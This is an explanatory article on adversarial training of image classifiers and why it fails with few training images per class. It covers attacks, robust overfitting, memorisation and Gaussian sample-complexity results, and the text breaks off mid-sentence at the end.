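# Why adversarial training fails when only a few adversarial examples per class are available

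## What is adversarial training, and what can be scarce in it?

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. During training, a program searches for a slight alteration of each image that would make the classifier, normally a neural network, get it wrong. The network then learns from the altered image with the correct label. Researchers developed the method on datasets with thousands of labelled images per class. It does much worse with only a handful per class, and proposed explanations include too little information in the sample, memorisation, loss of useful signal and forgetting.

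An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, while its true class stays the same. In a well-known demonstration, reprinted in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value is changed by at most 0.007, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong and it lies within a distance ε, called the perturbation budget, of a natural image x. For images, the distance is most often L∞, the largest change in any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every value up or down by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of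 255.

The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class, which stops being true when the budget is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a budget above half the brightness range lets an attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

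The effect of such small changes is easiest to explain with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that if an attacker shifts each of n pixel values by ε in the direction of its weight, and the weights have average size m, the output moves by εmn. The output can therefore change a lot in an image with many pixels, even though each pixel barely changes. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

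### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It uses the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

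Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of the same kind, and after each step it moves any pixel value that has left the budget back within it. The number in PGD-7 or PGD-20 is the number of steps.

The CW attack, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas FGSM and PGD search for the most damaging change within a size limit. It minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant times a term that shrinks as the score of a wrong class rises relative to the others. Mądry and colleagues use only the second term and optimise it with PGD steps under a fixed size limit, so "CW" in a results table can mean either procedure.

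AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), runs four attacks on every image. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. AutoAttack supplies the scores on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it.

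### One training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two nested problems. For a training set of n images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed images. Ideally, training would minimise the average worst-case loss over all images the classifier might meet, but it uses the average over n training images as a substitute.

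Suppose the next image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, shows a frog. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used, the step goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within 8 brightness steps of the photograph.
2. Compute, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss under the label "frog". Move each value by 2 in that direction, and clip whatever has strayed more than 8 from the original. Do this seven times.
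3. Feed the resulting picture to the network, still labelled "frog", and adjust the weights so that the loss on it falls.
4. Throw the perturbed picture away.

When training returns to the same frog picture, the weights have changed, so the search starts again and ends at a different adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with FGSM, continually regenerating the adversarial examples to fit the current network. Adjusting the weights on the worst picture found might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst picture changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that the loss will fall if the function is smooth and the maximisation is exact. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

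### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and robust error is the remainder. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines robust error as the probability that the allowed neighbourhood of an image contains an image the classifier gets wrong. Each unperturbed image belongs to its own neighbourhood, so under this definition robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

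A hypothetical classifier is trained on 50 images and tested on 1,000. It classifies 600 of the test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 60%. A PGD attack at 8/255 makes it misclassify 350 of those 600, leaving 250 correct, so its robust accuracy is 25% and its robust error is 75%. Under the same attack, it classifies 45 of the 50 training images correctly, or 90%. The robust generalisation gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, here 65 percentage points.

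Robust accuracy can be much lower on test images than on training images, even with plenty of data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 until it classified essentially the whole training set correctly under attack. On test images, its robust accuracy was 47%, a gap of about 50 points, while its clean accuracy was about 87%. The network had learned to recognise new photographs fairly well, but to resist perturbations mainly on photographs it had already seen.

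### What K counts

Training images can be scarce even when adversarial examples are plentiful. Seven gradient steps are enough to produce a new adversarial example, and a hundred passes over ten photographs of frogs yield a thousand. All of these lie within 8/255 of the original ten photographs, and none shows a different frog. In the objective above, computing time limits how often one can search for δ, while the size of the dataset fixes n. "Few adversarial examples per class" can therefore describe three situations, and K, the number of labelled examples per class in "K-shot", counts something different in each.

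The images to perturb can be scarce. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so K = 5,000. Keeping one image in a hundred gives K = 50. The defender can attack those 50 images as often as desired, with any known attack, but still has only 50 original images per class. Schmidt and colleagues shrink standard datasets this way to study the effect of sample size.

**Labelled images of a new class can be scarce.** *Defensive Few-shot Learning* (2019) gives the examples of rare species and medical diseases, where only a few labelled images of the new class exist but other classes have many. Researchers call the classes with many images base classes and the others novel classes. They test on small "N-way K-shot" tasks, which have N novel classes and K labelled images of each. In *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022)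 use Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 images each, split into 64 base classes, 16 for validation and 20 novel classes. Their 5-way 1-shot and 5-way 5-shot tasks supply only 5 and 25 labelled images, compared with 38,400 images of base classes. They run adversarial training on the base classes only, then fit a simple classifier to unperturbed images of the novel classes. No adversarial examples of novel classes enter training, so any robustness on those classes must carry over from other classes. Other methods use meta-learning, which trains the model on many such small tasks.

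**Examples of a new attack can be scarce** even when clean images are plentiful. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) considers a defender who faces attacks that someone else invented. The defender has no program for running them, only examples that web crawlers, security staff and users have sent in. The paper uses K = 10, meaning ten adversarial images per class for each new attack, or 100 in all on CIFAR-10. (Wang and colleagues call this stock the "defense budget", which is unrelated to ε.) The defender also has the full training set and can run PGD, but cannot perform the inner maximisation for the new attack, because the perturbations are fixed and nobody can compute new ones to match when the weights change.

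A result for K = 10 in one of these settings is weak evidence about K = 10 in another. The defender in Wang and colleagues' setup has 5,000 photographs of frogs, so a failure there cannot come from a shortage of information about frogs. A defender with ten photographs and every known attack program has no use for a method that makes the most of a few collected adversarial examples.

### Two ways to fail

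Low robust accuracy on test images can mean that the network never fitted its perturbed training images, or that it fitted them but failed to generalise. Robust accuracy on the training images distinguishes the two cases. In the invented example above it was 90%, so the network had failed to generalise. The gap between training and test robust accuracy is informative only alongside the training figure. Had training accuracy been 30% in the example, the gap would have been only 5 points, which would look excellent even though the classifier had learned almost nothing.

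When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks failed to fit the data and ended up giving the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. The networks were too small for the harder task. Scarcity was not the cause, because the training used full standard datasets. A bigger network may fix this kind of failure, but more images probably would not.

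Failure to generalise also has two forms, since robustness may not extend to new images or to new attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues withstood PGD on its training images but not on new ones. This gap can widen late in training, when robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but starts to fall on test images, which is called robust overfitting. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against FGSM with a large budget, it overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. A defender who has collected ten adversarial examples per class faces both problems, because the next adversarial image will probably show a different object and carry a different perturbation.

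### Stored and recomputed test attacks

A robust accuracy means little without the attack behind it. Mådry and colleagues tested one and the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%, on perturbed images from several origins, always with a budget of 8/255:

| Network used to compute the perturbed test images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A copy with ordinary training | PGD-7 | 86.0% |
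| A separately trained robust copy | PGD-7 | 64.2% |
| The tested network itself | PGD-7 | 50.0% |
| The tested network itself | PGD-20 | 45.8% |

The network looks nearly invulnerable when tested on the images in the top row. The results vary because robust error counts an input as an error if any image in its allowed neighbourhood fools the classifier. A stored adversarial image is only one image from that neighbourhood, chosen because it fooled a different network, and two networks share only some of their weak points. An attack recomputed against the finished model uses that model's own gradients to find its weak points.

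An exhaustive search would always find an image at least as harmful as any stored image within the same budget. Real searches are not exhaustive, so a weak one can find a less harmful image than the stored one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with FGSM and found an error rate of 17.9% on FGSM images recomputed against it, but 19.6% on images computed against the old, undefended network. One likely reason is what Carlini and colleagues call gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein found an extreme case in which a published CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy against one of their PGD variants but 40.22% against AutoAttack as a whole.

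An evaluation should therefore at least recompute a standard attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks "of very limited utility". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to test them adaptively. They argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tailored to the defence, and Croce and Hein themselves offer AutoAttack only as a minimum. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 of them. PGD-based adversarial training held up well, with the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model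 from Mądry and colleagues falling from 47.04% to 44.04%.

In the setting with collected attack examples, most tests use stored adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues compute their test images against the unprotected network and assume an attacker who does not know that a defence exists. Their accuracies are therefore more comparable to the 86.0% at the top of the table than to the 45.8% at the bottom.

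## What happens to accuracy as training images become fewer?

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with fewer images by training networks from scratch on smaller and smaller random subsets of standard datasets. They ran the experiment after seeing very different results on two datasets. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of around 90% on test images, fairly close to its robust accuracy on training images. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 47% on test images, despite good clean accuracy. They suspected that CIFAR-10 has enough images for ordinary recognition but too few for robust recognition.

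### Shrinking the dataset

They added a third dataset, SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers. Each subset had equal numbers of images from each class, and each larger subset contained all the smaller ones, so chance in selecting the images has less effect on the shape of the curve. They trained against PGD attacks with 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other two datasets, and used 20 steps in every test. For each subset, they trained networks against several perturbation budgets, then plotted the best result from any of these networks at each test budget. The curves therefore show roughly the best results possible with each amount of data, and depend less on one particular training setup.

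On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) took many more training images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack). SVHN is large enough to show the curves levelling off. Clean accuracy on SVHN reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did, so adding images still improved robust accuracy after clean accuracy had stopped rising.

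The number of extra training images needed for robust accuracy depends on the kind of image. Pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, so a network can remove much of a small perturbation by treating almost-black as black. Schmidt and colleagues built this step into the network by replacing its first layer with two fixed filters, one of which outputs zero for every pixel value below ε. As their theory had predicted, the network then needed significantly fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. Similar filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take the full range of values.

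The accuracies on these curves are out of date. The 47% on CIFAR-10 was the best published result in 2018. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) cites 62.5% for a method that adds unlabelled images, and *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports 56.8% from plain PGD training stopped earlier. The ordering of the curves has held up better. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and concluded that a model that is both accurate and robust needs more training samples than one that is only accurate.

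### From 500 images per class downwards

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) tested a variant of adversarial training on one-tenth of CIFAR-10, or 500 images per class. The network reached 73.3% clean accuracy and 25.1% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255. A 100-step attack lowered robust accuracy only to 24.5%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on all 5,000 images per class reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but training on a tenth of the images seems to reduce clean accuracy by about a sixth and robust accuracy by nearly half.

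Raghunathan and colleagues used still fewer images, down to 125 per class, and smaller perturbation budgets of 1/255 to 4/255 to study how adversarial training affects clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised the error rate on unperturbed test images compared with ordinary training, and the gap grew as the dataset shrank. They left out subsets with fewer than about 100 images per class because test accuracy there was only 20% to 50%. Since robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, a network trained on so few images would fail on at least half of the test images under attack, and probably on many more.

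They also observed the opposite in two cases. With 10 CIFAR-10 images per class, the adversarially trained network could be slightly more accurate on unperturbed images than the ordinary one. On MNIST it was generally more accurate, and its advantage was largest with the fewest training images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) similarly reports that, with little data, adversarial training can work like data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of training images. The benefit was clearest on MNIST.

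Raghunathan and colleagues built a toy problem in which adversarial training can either help or hurt. The inputs are nearly always whole numbers, and the correct output equals the input, so a straight line fits them. Very occasionally an input is slightly off, say 3.1 instead of 3, and the correct output is still 3. A predictor that also gets these inputs right must be flat around every whole number and rise in between, like a staircase.

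With 40 samples, mostly whole numbers, ordinary training fits a straight line, which also works for whole numbers missing from the sample. Adversarial training must make the curve flat around each number in the sample, and the resulting staircase is wrong at the missing numbers. With 25,000 samples, the data include every step, and the staircase does better than the line. If the correct output is the same for every input, the robust predictor is also a straight line, and adversarial training does better than ordinary training at every sample size.

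Training on this toy problem cannot get stuck in a false minimum, so the poor result on 40 samples comes entirely from having too few samples. The amount of data needed depends on how much more complicated the robust solution is than the ordinary one. This would explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10, although nobody can directly measure how complicated the robust solution is for photographs.

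All these small-sample results concern clean accuracy. Curves of robust accuracy under an ordinary pixel-bounded attack are hard to find for training sets as small as tens of images per class. *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (2021) measures robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 128, 256 and 512 labelled images per class, to test a regulariser (an added penalty that restrains the network). *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reduces the training set of CIFAR-100, which starts with only 500 images in each of its 100 classes. Adversarial training from scratch produced less accuracy and less robustness than adversarial training that started from a network already made robust on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The sample-size curve in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022)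 covers very small datasets, but its attack alters the lighting of the picture.

### Does the network fail to fit or fail to generalise?

With fewer training images, adversarially trained networks still fit those images but fail to generalise, at least down to the smallest training sets for which anyone has reported training accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks of Raghunathan and colleagues classified every unperturbed training image correctly at every subset size, and in most cases more than 98% of the perturbed ones. On MNIST, they cut the dataset by a factor of up to 500, which leaves 12 images per class. Even then, with perturbations of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, robust accuracy on the training images stayed above 99%.

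The CIFAR-10 budgets in that experiment were at most half the usual 8/255, so networks might still fail to fit the training images under stronger attacks. However, Raghunathan and colleagues quote 100% robust accuracy on the training images for a network trained against PGD on the whole of CIFAR-10. Weights that withstand an attack on all 50,000 images also withstand it on any 500 of them. A network of that size can therefore fit any subset, and would fail to do so only if training didn't find suitable weights.

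Adversarial training sometimes fails to find good weights. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reports that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on MNIST when data are plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this to training that had not converged, even after many passes through the data. When they used a different standard method to initialize the weights, adversarial training converged faster and no longer lowered clean accuracy. The change made no difference to ordinary training.

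### Robust overfitting

Fitting the perturbed training images completely may also make a network worse. Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training differs in this way from ordinary deep learning, where test error tends to keep falling, or at least stay level, after the network has fitted every training image. Practitioners of ordinary deep learning therefore usually train for as long as they can.

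Their main example repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a large network and a 10-step PGD attack limited to perturbations of up to 8/255. Training runs for 200 passes through the data. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, drops by a factor of ten after pass 100 and again after pass 150.

1. During the first 100 passes the weights move in large steps, and the network gradually learns to resist the attack on both training and test images.
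2. Just after the first cut in the learning rate, robust error on test images drops sharply, to 43.2%.
3. From then on, robust error on the training images keeps falling while robust error on the test images rises.
4. At the end, robust test error is 51.4%, which is 8.2 percentage points worse than at the best moment.

The loss of robustness does not show up in clean test error, which fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best point in training to 13.4% at the end. Images misclassified without an attack also count as robust errors, so subtracting clean error from robust error gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly until they are attacked. That share rose from about 29% to 38%, which accounts for all of the increase in robust error.

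The same thing happened on other datasets:

| Dataset | Budget | Robust test error, best moment | Robust test error, end | Clean test error, best moment | Clean test error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

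The ImageNet figures come from further training of a network that others had released, and they fluctuate considerably from one training pass to the next. The "best moment" is when robust test error is lowest.

Rice and colleagues ruled out several ordinary causes of robust overfitting. When they lowered the learning rate gradually, robust test error followed a smoother curve but still rose eventually, and its lowest point was higher than with a sudden cut. On SVHN, where training starts with a lower learning rate, the error began to rise before any cut. Robust overfitting also occurred when they trained with FGSM instead of PGD.

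Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, and nothing measured on the training images reveals it. A network trained against FGSM can also fail by having no defence against PGD, but a stronger attack on the training images exposes that failure immediately.

Excess network size isn't a simple cause of the overfitting either. Doubling the network's width lowered the robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best point in training, and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end. The larger network also overfitted, but it did better throughout. Choosing a small network to avoid overfitting, as someone with little data might, would have been a mistake, at least on the full CIFAR-10.

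### Early stopping

The obvious remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when they performed best. It worked so well that it changed how researchers interpreted earlier results. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that many regarded as a clear advance over the PGD method, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, but that figure came from an early set of weights. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. Plain PGD training, with the same attack and the same type of network, reached 42.3% at its best point. Rice and colleagues argue that early stopping alone can match nearly all the gains reported for newer algorithms until then.

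Using the test images to choose when to stop training is a form of cheating, because they are supposed to represent unseen images. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and stopped when robust accuracy on those was highest. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when the test images were used to choose the stopping point.

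They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, without early stopping: two penalties on large weights, hiding a random patch of each image, and blending pairs of images. With the best settings for each, robust error at the end of training was still between 48.8% and 55.2%. Combining a penalty with early stopping helped little more than early stopping alone. Only adding unlabelled images brought a significant further gain.

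All of these results come from full datasets, and early stopping is harder to use on small ones. With 50 images per class, CIFAR-10 has 500 training images, half as many as Rice and colleagues set aside for validation alone. Setting aside 100 would remove a fifth of the training data. An accuracy near 50% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 1.6 points on 1,000. That error is large relative to the 8 points of accuracy lost to robust overfitting on the full dataset, so the best point to stop training would be hard to identify.

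It is also unclear whether robust overfitting gets worse as images become fewer. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and its robust error rose by 6.7 points from its lowest value to the end of training. On CIFAR-10 the rise was 8.2 points with a larger network, and 7.7 points in a later experiment with a network of similar size. These results don't show overfitting getting worse with fewer images per class, but CIFAR-100 is a poor substitute for a smaller CIFAR-10 because it has ten times as many classes and the same total number of images.

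Early stopping recovers only part of the missing accuracy under attack. Even at its best checkpoint, the network trained on the full dataset misclassified 43.2% of test images under attack, three times its error rate on clean images. Unless robust overfitting is far more severe on small datasets, something else must cause most of the failure there.

### Memorisation

Rice and colleagues left the cause of robust overfitting open. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the network memorises labels that are too confident for some of the perturbed images.

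They first asked whether a network can memorise perturbed images at all. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so one frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". Because no rule connects these labels to the pictures, a network can fit them only by memorising each image. Researchers already knew that ordinary training can do this. It is harder when the images are adversarially perturbed, because the network must give the same arbitrary label to every slightly altered version of an image.

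With correct labels, PGD training and TRADES both fit the training images almost perfectly. When Dong and colleagues used random labels instead, TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the perturbed training images, but PGD training did not converge with any network, optimiser, number of attack steps or perturbation budget they tried.

The explanation lies in the two losses. PGD training minimises the loss on the perturbed image only. TRADES minimises

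$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \cdot \max_{x'} D\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

where f(x) stands for the class probabilities that the network assigns to the unperturbed image x, x′ ranges over its allowed perturbations, D measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the balance. The first term lets the network memorise the unperturbed images before it deals with the perturbations. For the first 25 passes clean accuracy was indeed rising while robust accuracy was not.

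PGD training has no such easy first stage, and its gradients are unstable. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the loss on the unperturbed image with respect to the weights θ, and let g_adv(θ) be the same for the worst perturbed image. Dong and colleagues prove that

$$\|g_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1) - g_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|g(\theta_1) - g(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon C$$

where C limits how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. If the weights move only slightly, the first term on the right is close to zero. The second term stays the same size, because a small change in the weights can send the worst perturbation to a different corner of the neighbourhood. An upper bound only permits such jumps, but Dong and colleagues also measured the gradients and found that they did change abruptly. When they began with the unperturbed images and shifted the weight gradually to the perturbed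 ones, PGD training fitted the random labels as well.

These experiments show that the network has the capacity to memorise 50,000 perturbed images, but not whether it does so when the labels are correct. Dong and colleagues have a more specific hypothesis for that case. Standard training uses full confidence in the correct class as the target for every image, but some photographs lie close to the border between two classes, such as a cat that could almost pass for a dog. Once an attacker has moved such a picture 8/255 towards "dog", full confidence in "cat" is arguably the wrong target, even though the label is correct for the original photograph. According to this hypothesis, the network learns the easy images first and begins to memorise the hard ones after the learning rate is cut, which makes it less accurate on test images.

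Two observations support the hypothesis. First, robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation budget was small, as one would expect if the labels become misleading only when the perturbations are large enough. Second, the same images are hard for different networks, so the difficulty comes from the images and not from a particular training run. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order.

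Both observations are consistent with other explanations. A smaller budget makes the whole task easier, so many explanations of robust overfitting would lead us to expect less of it. An image can be hard for every network because it lies near a border between classes or because it is unusual and the dataset contains nothing like it. A shortage of data would produce hard images of the second kind even if every label were a sensible target.

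A remedy based on the hypothesis provides better evidence for it. The training program keeps a running average of the network's predicted probabilities for each training image and penalises the network for departing from that average. This prevents the network from becoming fully confident late in training about images it has long been unsure of. On CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD training alone fell from a peak of 47.7% to 41.8% at the end of training. With the penalty, it fell from 50.6% to 49.6%. On SVHN, the penalty reduced the decline from 8.4 points to 0.8.

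The remedy removes most of the decline and raises the best accuracy reached during training by about 3 points, so overconfidence on hard images seems to contribute to robust overfitting. But the network still misclassifies half the test images under attack, so memorised labels explain only a modest part of the gap between training and test accuracy.

Co-teaching, a competing remedy, trains two networks side by side, each of which selects training images with apparently reliable labels for the other. Like the penalty, it nearly eliminated the decline under AutoAttack, but its final robust accuracy was 48.5%, about a point lower than the penalty's. Dong and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the images it leaves out. If hard images are partly misleading and partly irreplaceable, removing them should reduce accuracy even more when each class has only a few dozen images.

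*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, infers that memorisation is not the source of adversarial vulnerability. It bases this on an earlier claim that vulnerability comes from non-robust features, which are patterns that help to classify images but that small perturbations can reverse. The inference is tentative, because the survey acknowledges a lack of studies on the point. Dong and colleagues propose memorisation as the reason robust accuracy declines late in adversarial training. Both claims could be true, because the survey's claim is about why adversarial examples exist.

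Dong and colleagues, like Rice and colleagues, worked only with full datasets, and applying their explanation to a few images per class requires an extra assumption. A random hundredth of CIFAR-10 would have about the same share of photographs near a class border, and about the same share of misleading labels, as the full dataset. But each misleading label could do more harm, because when the model memorises an image of a cat-like dog, there are fewer images of ordinary dogs around it to keep the border in place. This conjecture could be tested by training on 50 images per class with and without the penalty on overconfidence, and checking whether the penalty adds more than the 3 points it adds on the full dataset.

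## Why does resisting perturbations take more examples than ordinary classification?

A better training procedure might fix memorisation, but Schmidt and colleagues argue that it can't fix part of the failure, because a small sample contains too little information about the classes. Their 2018 paper describes a classification problem that can be solved with one example if nobody tampers with the test images. They prove that resisting an attacker in the same problem takes many more examples, whatever the classifier and training method.

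### The Gaussian model

The problem has two classes, with labels +1 and −1. An image is a list of d pixel values. The average image of class +1 is θ, and the average image of class −1 is its exact opposite, −θ. To produce an image, toss a fair coin for the label y, start from yθ, and add independent noise to every pixel from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

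The learner receives n such images with their labels and must classify new ones. The length of θ is √d, so a typical pixel of θ has magnitude about 1. The budget ε is on the same scale, so ε = 0.25 lets an attacker cancel about a quarter of the class average in a typical pixel.

A simple learner multiplies each training image by its label and averages the results:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

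It then classifies a new image by multiplying each pixel value by its weight in w and adding up the products. It outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise.

Schmidt and colleagues prove three results about this problem. Here, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants that do not depend on d.

1. If σ is at most c₁d^(1/4), a single training image is enough. With high probability, the resulting weights misclassify at most 1% of unperturbed images.
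2. With similarly limited noise and a budget of up to 1/4, c₂ε²√d training images are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. If the budget is below ¼d^(−1/4), one image is still enough.
3. If σ equals c₁d^(1/4), θ is random, and n is below c₃ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

A classifier that gives the same answer to every image has a robust error of exactly one half, because no attack can change its answer and it is right about one of the two classes. So with fewer examples than the bound in the third result, no algorithm does appreciably better than this classifier. For a fixed perturbation budget, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as √d, while ordinary classification still needs only one.

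### How small errors add up

Each weight equals the correct value θ_j plus an estimation error with standard deviation σ/√n. These errors do little harm on an unperturbed image because they are as likely to raise the total as to lower it, so they mostly cancel across many pixels. The evidence for the correct class grows in proportion to d, while the random part grows only in proportion to √d.

An attacker who knows the weights can use the shift that Goodfellow and colleagues described for linear classifiers. It moves the score by ε|w_j| in the attacker's favor at every pixel j, even where the weight is nearly all estimation error. These changes never cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of pixels d, as does the evidence for the correct class.

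Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give an exact formula for the robust error of any linear classifier. For the model above it becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\,\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Here ⟨w,θ⟩ is the average evidence for the correct class, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₂ is the length of w, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary error.

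Suppose images have 10,000 pixels, θ equals 1 in every pixel, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. After one training image, the weights average 1 but have a standard deviation of 5, so about 42% have the wrong sign. Even so, the evidence for the correct class, summed over all pixels, averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of only about 2,550, so the ordinary error is about 0.004%.

Adding or subtracting 0.5 at random in every pixel would typically move the total by about 255. An attacker with the same budget moves it by about 20,300, twice the evidence, and the robust error is nearly 100%. More training images shrink the estimation errors, which leaves the attacker less to exploit:

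| Training images | Largest shift by the attacker | Ordinary error | Robust error, sample mean | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,300 | 0.004% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 10,800 | practically 0 | 71% | 50% |
| 9 | 7,800 | practically 0 | 1% | 0.2% |

The second and third columns refer to the sample-mean classifier. All the figures are approximate because they use average values for sums that vary from sample to sample. With four training images, for example, the classifier's robust error would usually fall between about 65% and 77%.

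The last column shows adversarial training in its simplest linear form, which finds the fixed-length weights that give the highest average worst-case total on the training images. The solution takes the sample mean, shrinks every weight by ε, and sets any weight smaller than ε to zero. This removes some of the weights that are mostly error. It makes a real difference with four or nine images but changes almost nothing with one.

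The example also reproduces a pattern seen in neural networks, which resist attacks on their training images but not on new ones. The sample-mean classifier produces a total of about 260,000 on its single training image, because the weights contain that image's own noise. The attacker can remove only 20,300 of that total. A new image has different noise, so only the 10,000 from θ remains, which is less than the attacker can remove.

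The formula also shows where √d comes from. When the weights are mostly error, the attacker's shift stays smaller than the evidence if n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ². This expression doesn't contain d, so adding pixels without changing the noise in each one would not raise the number of examples needed. But Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the number of pixels, up to the most that ordinary classification from one example can tolerate. At that limit σ² is proportional to √d, so the number of examples needed is proportional to ε²√d.

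### Why a better algorithm would not help

The table covers two particular learners. To cover all of them, Schmidt and colleagues ask what anyone could know about θ after seeing n images. They draw each pixel of θ from a standard normal distribution and allow the learner to know this. The best estimate of θ is then

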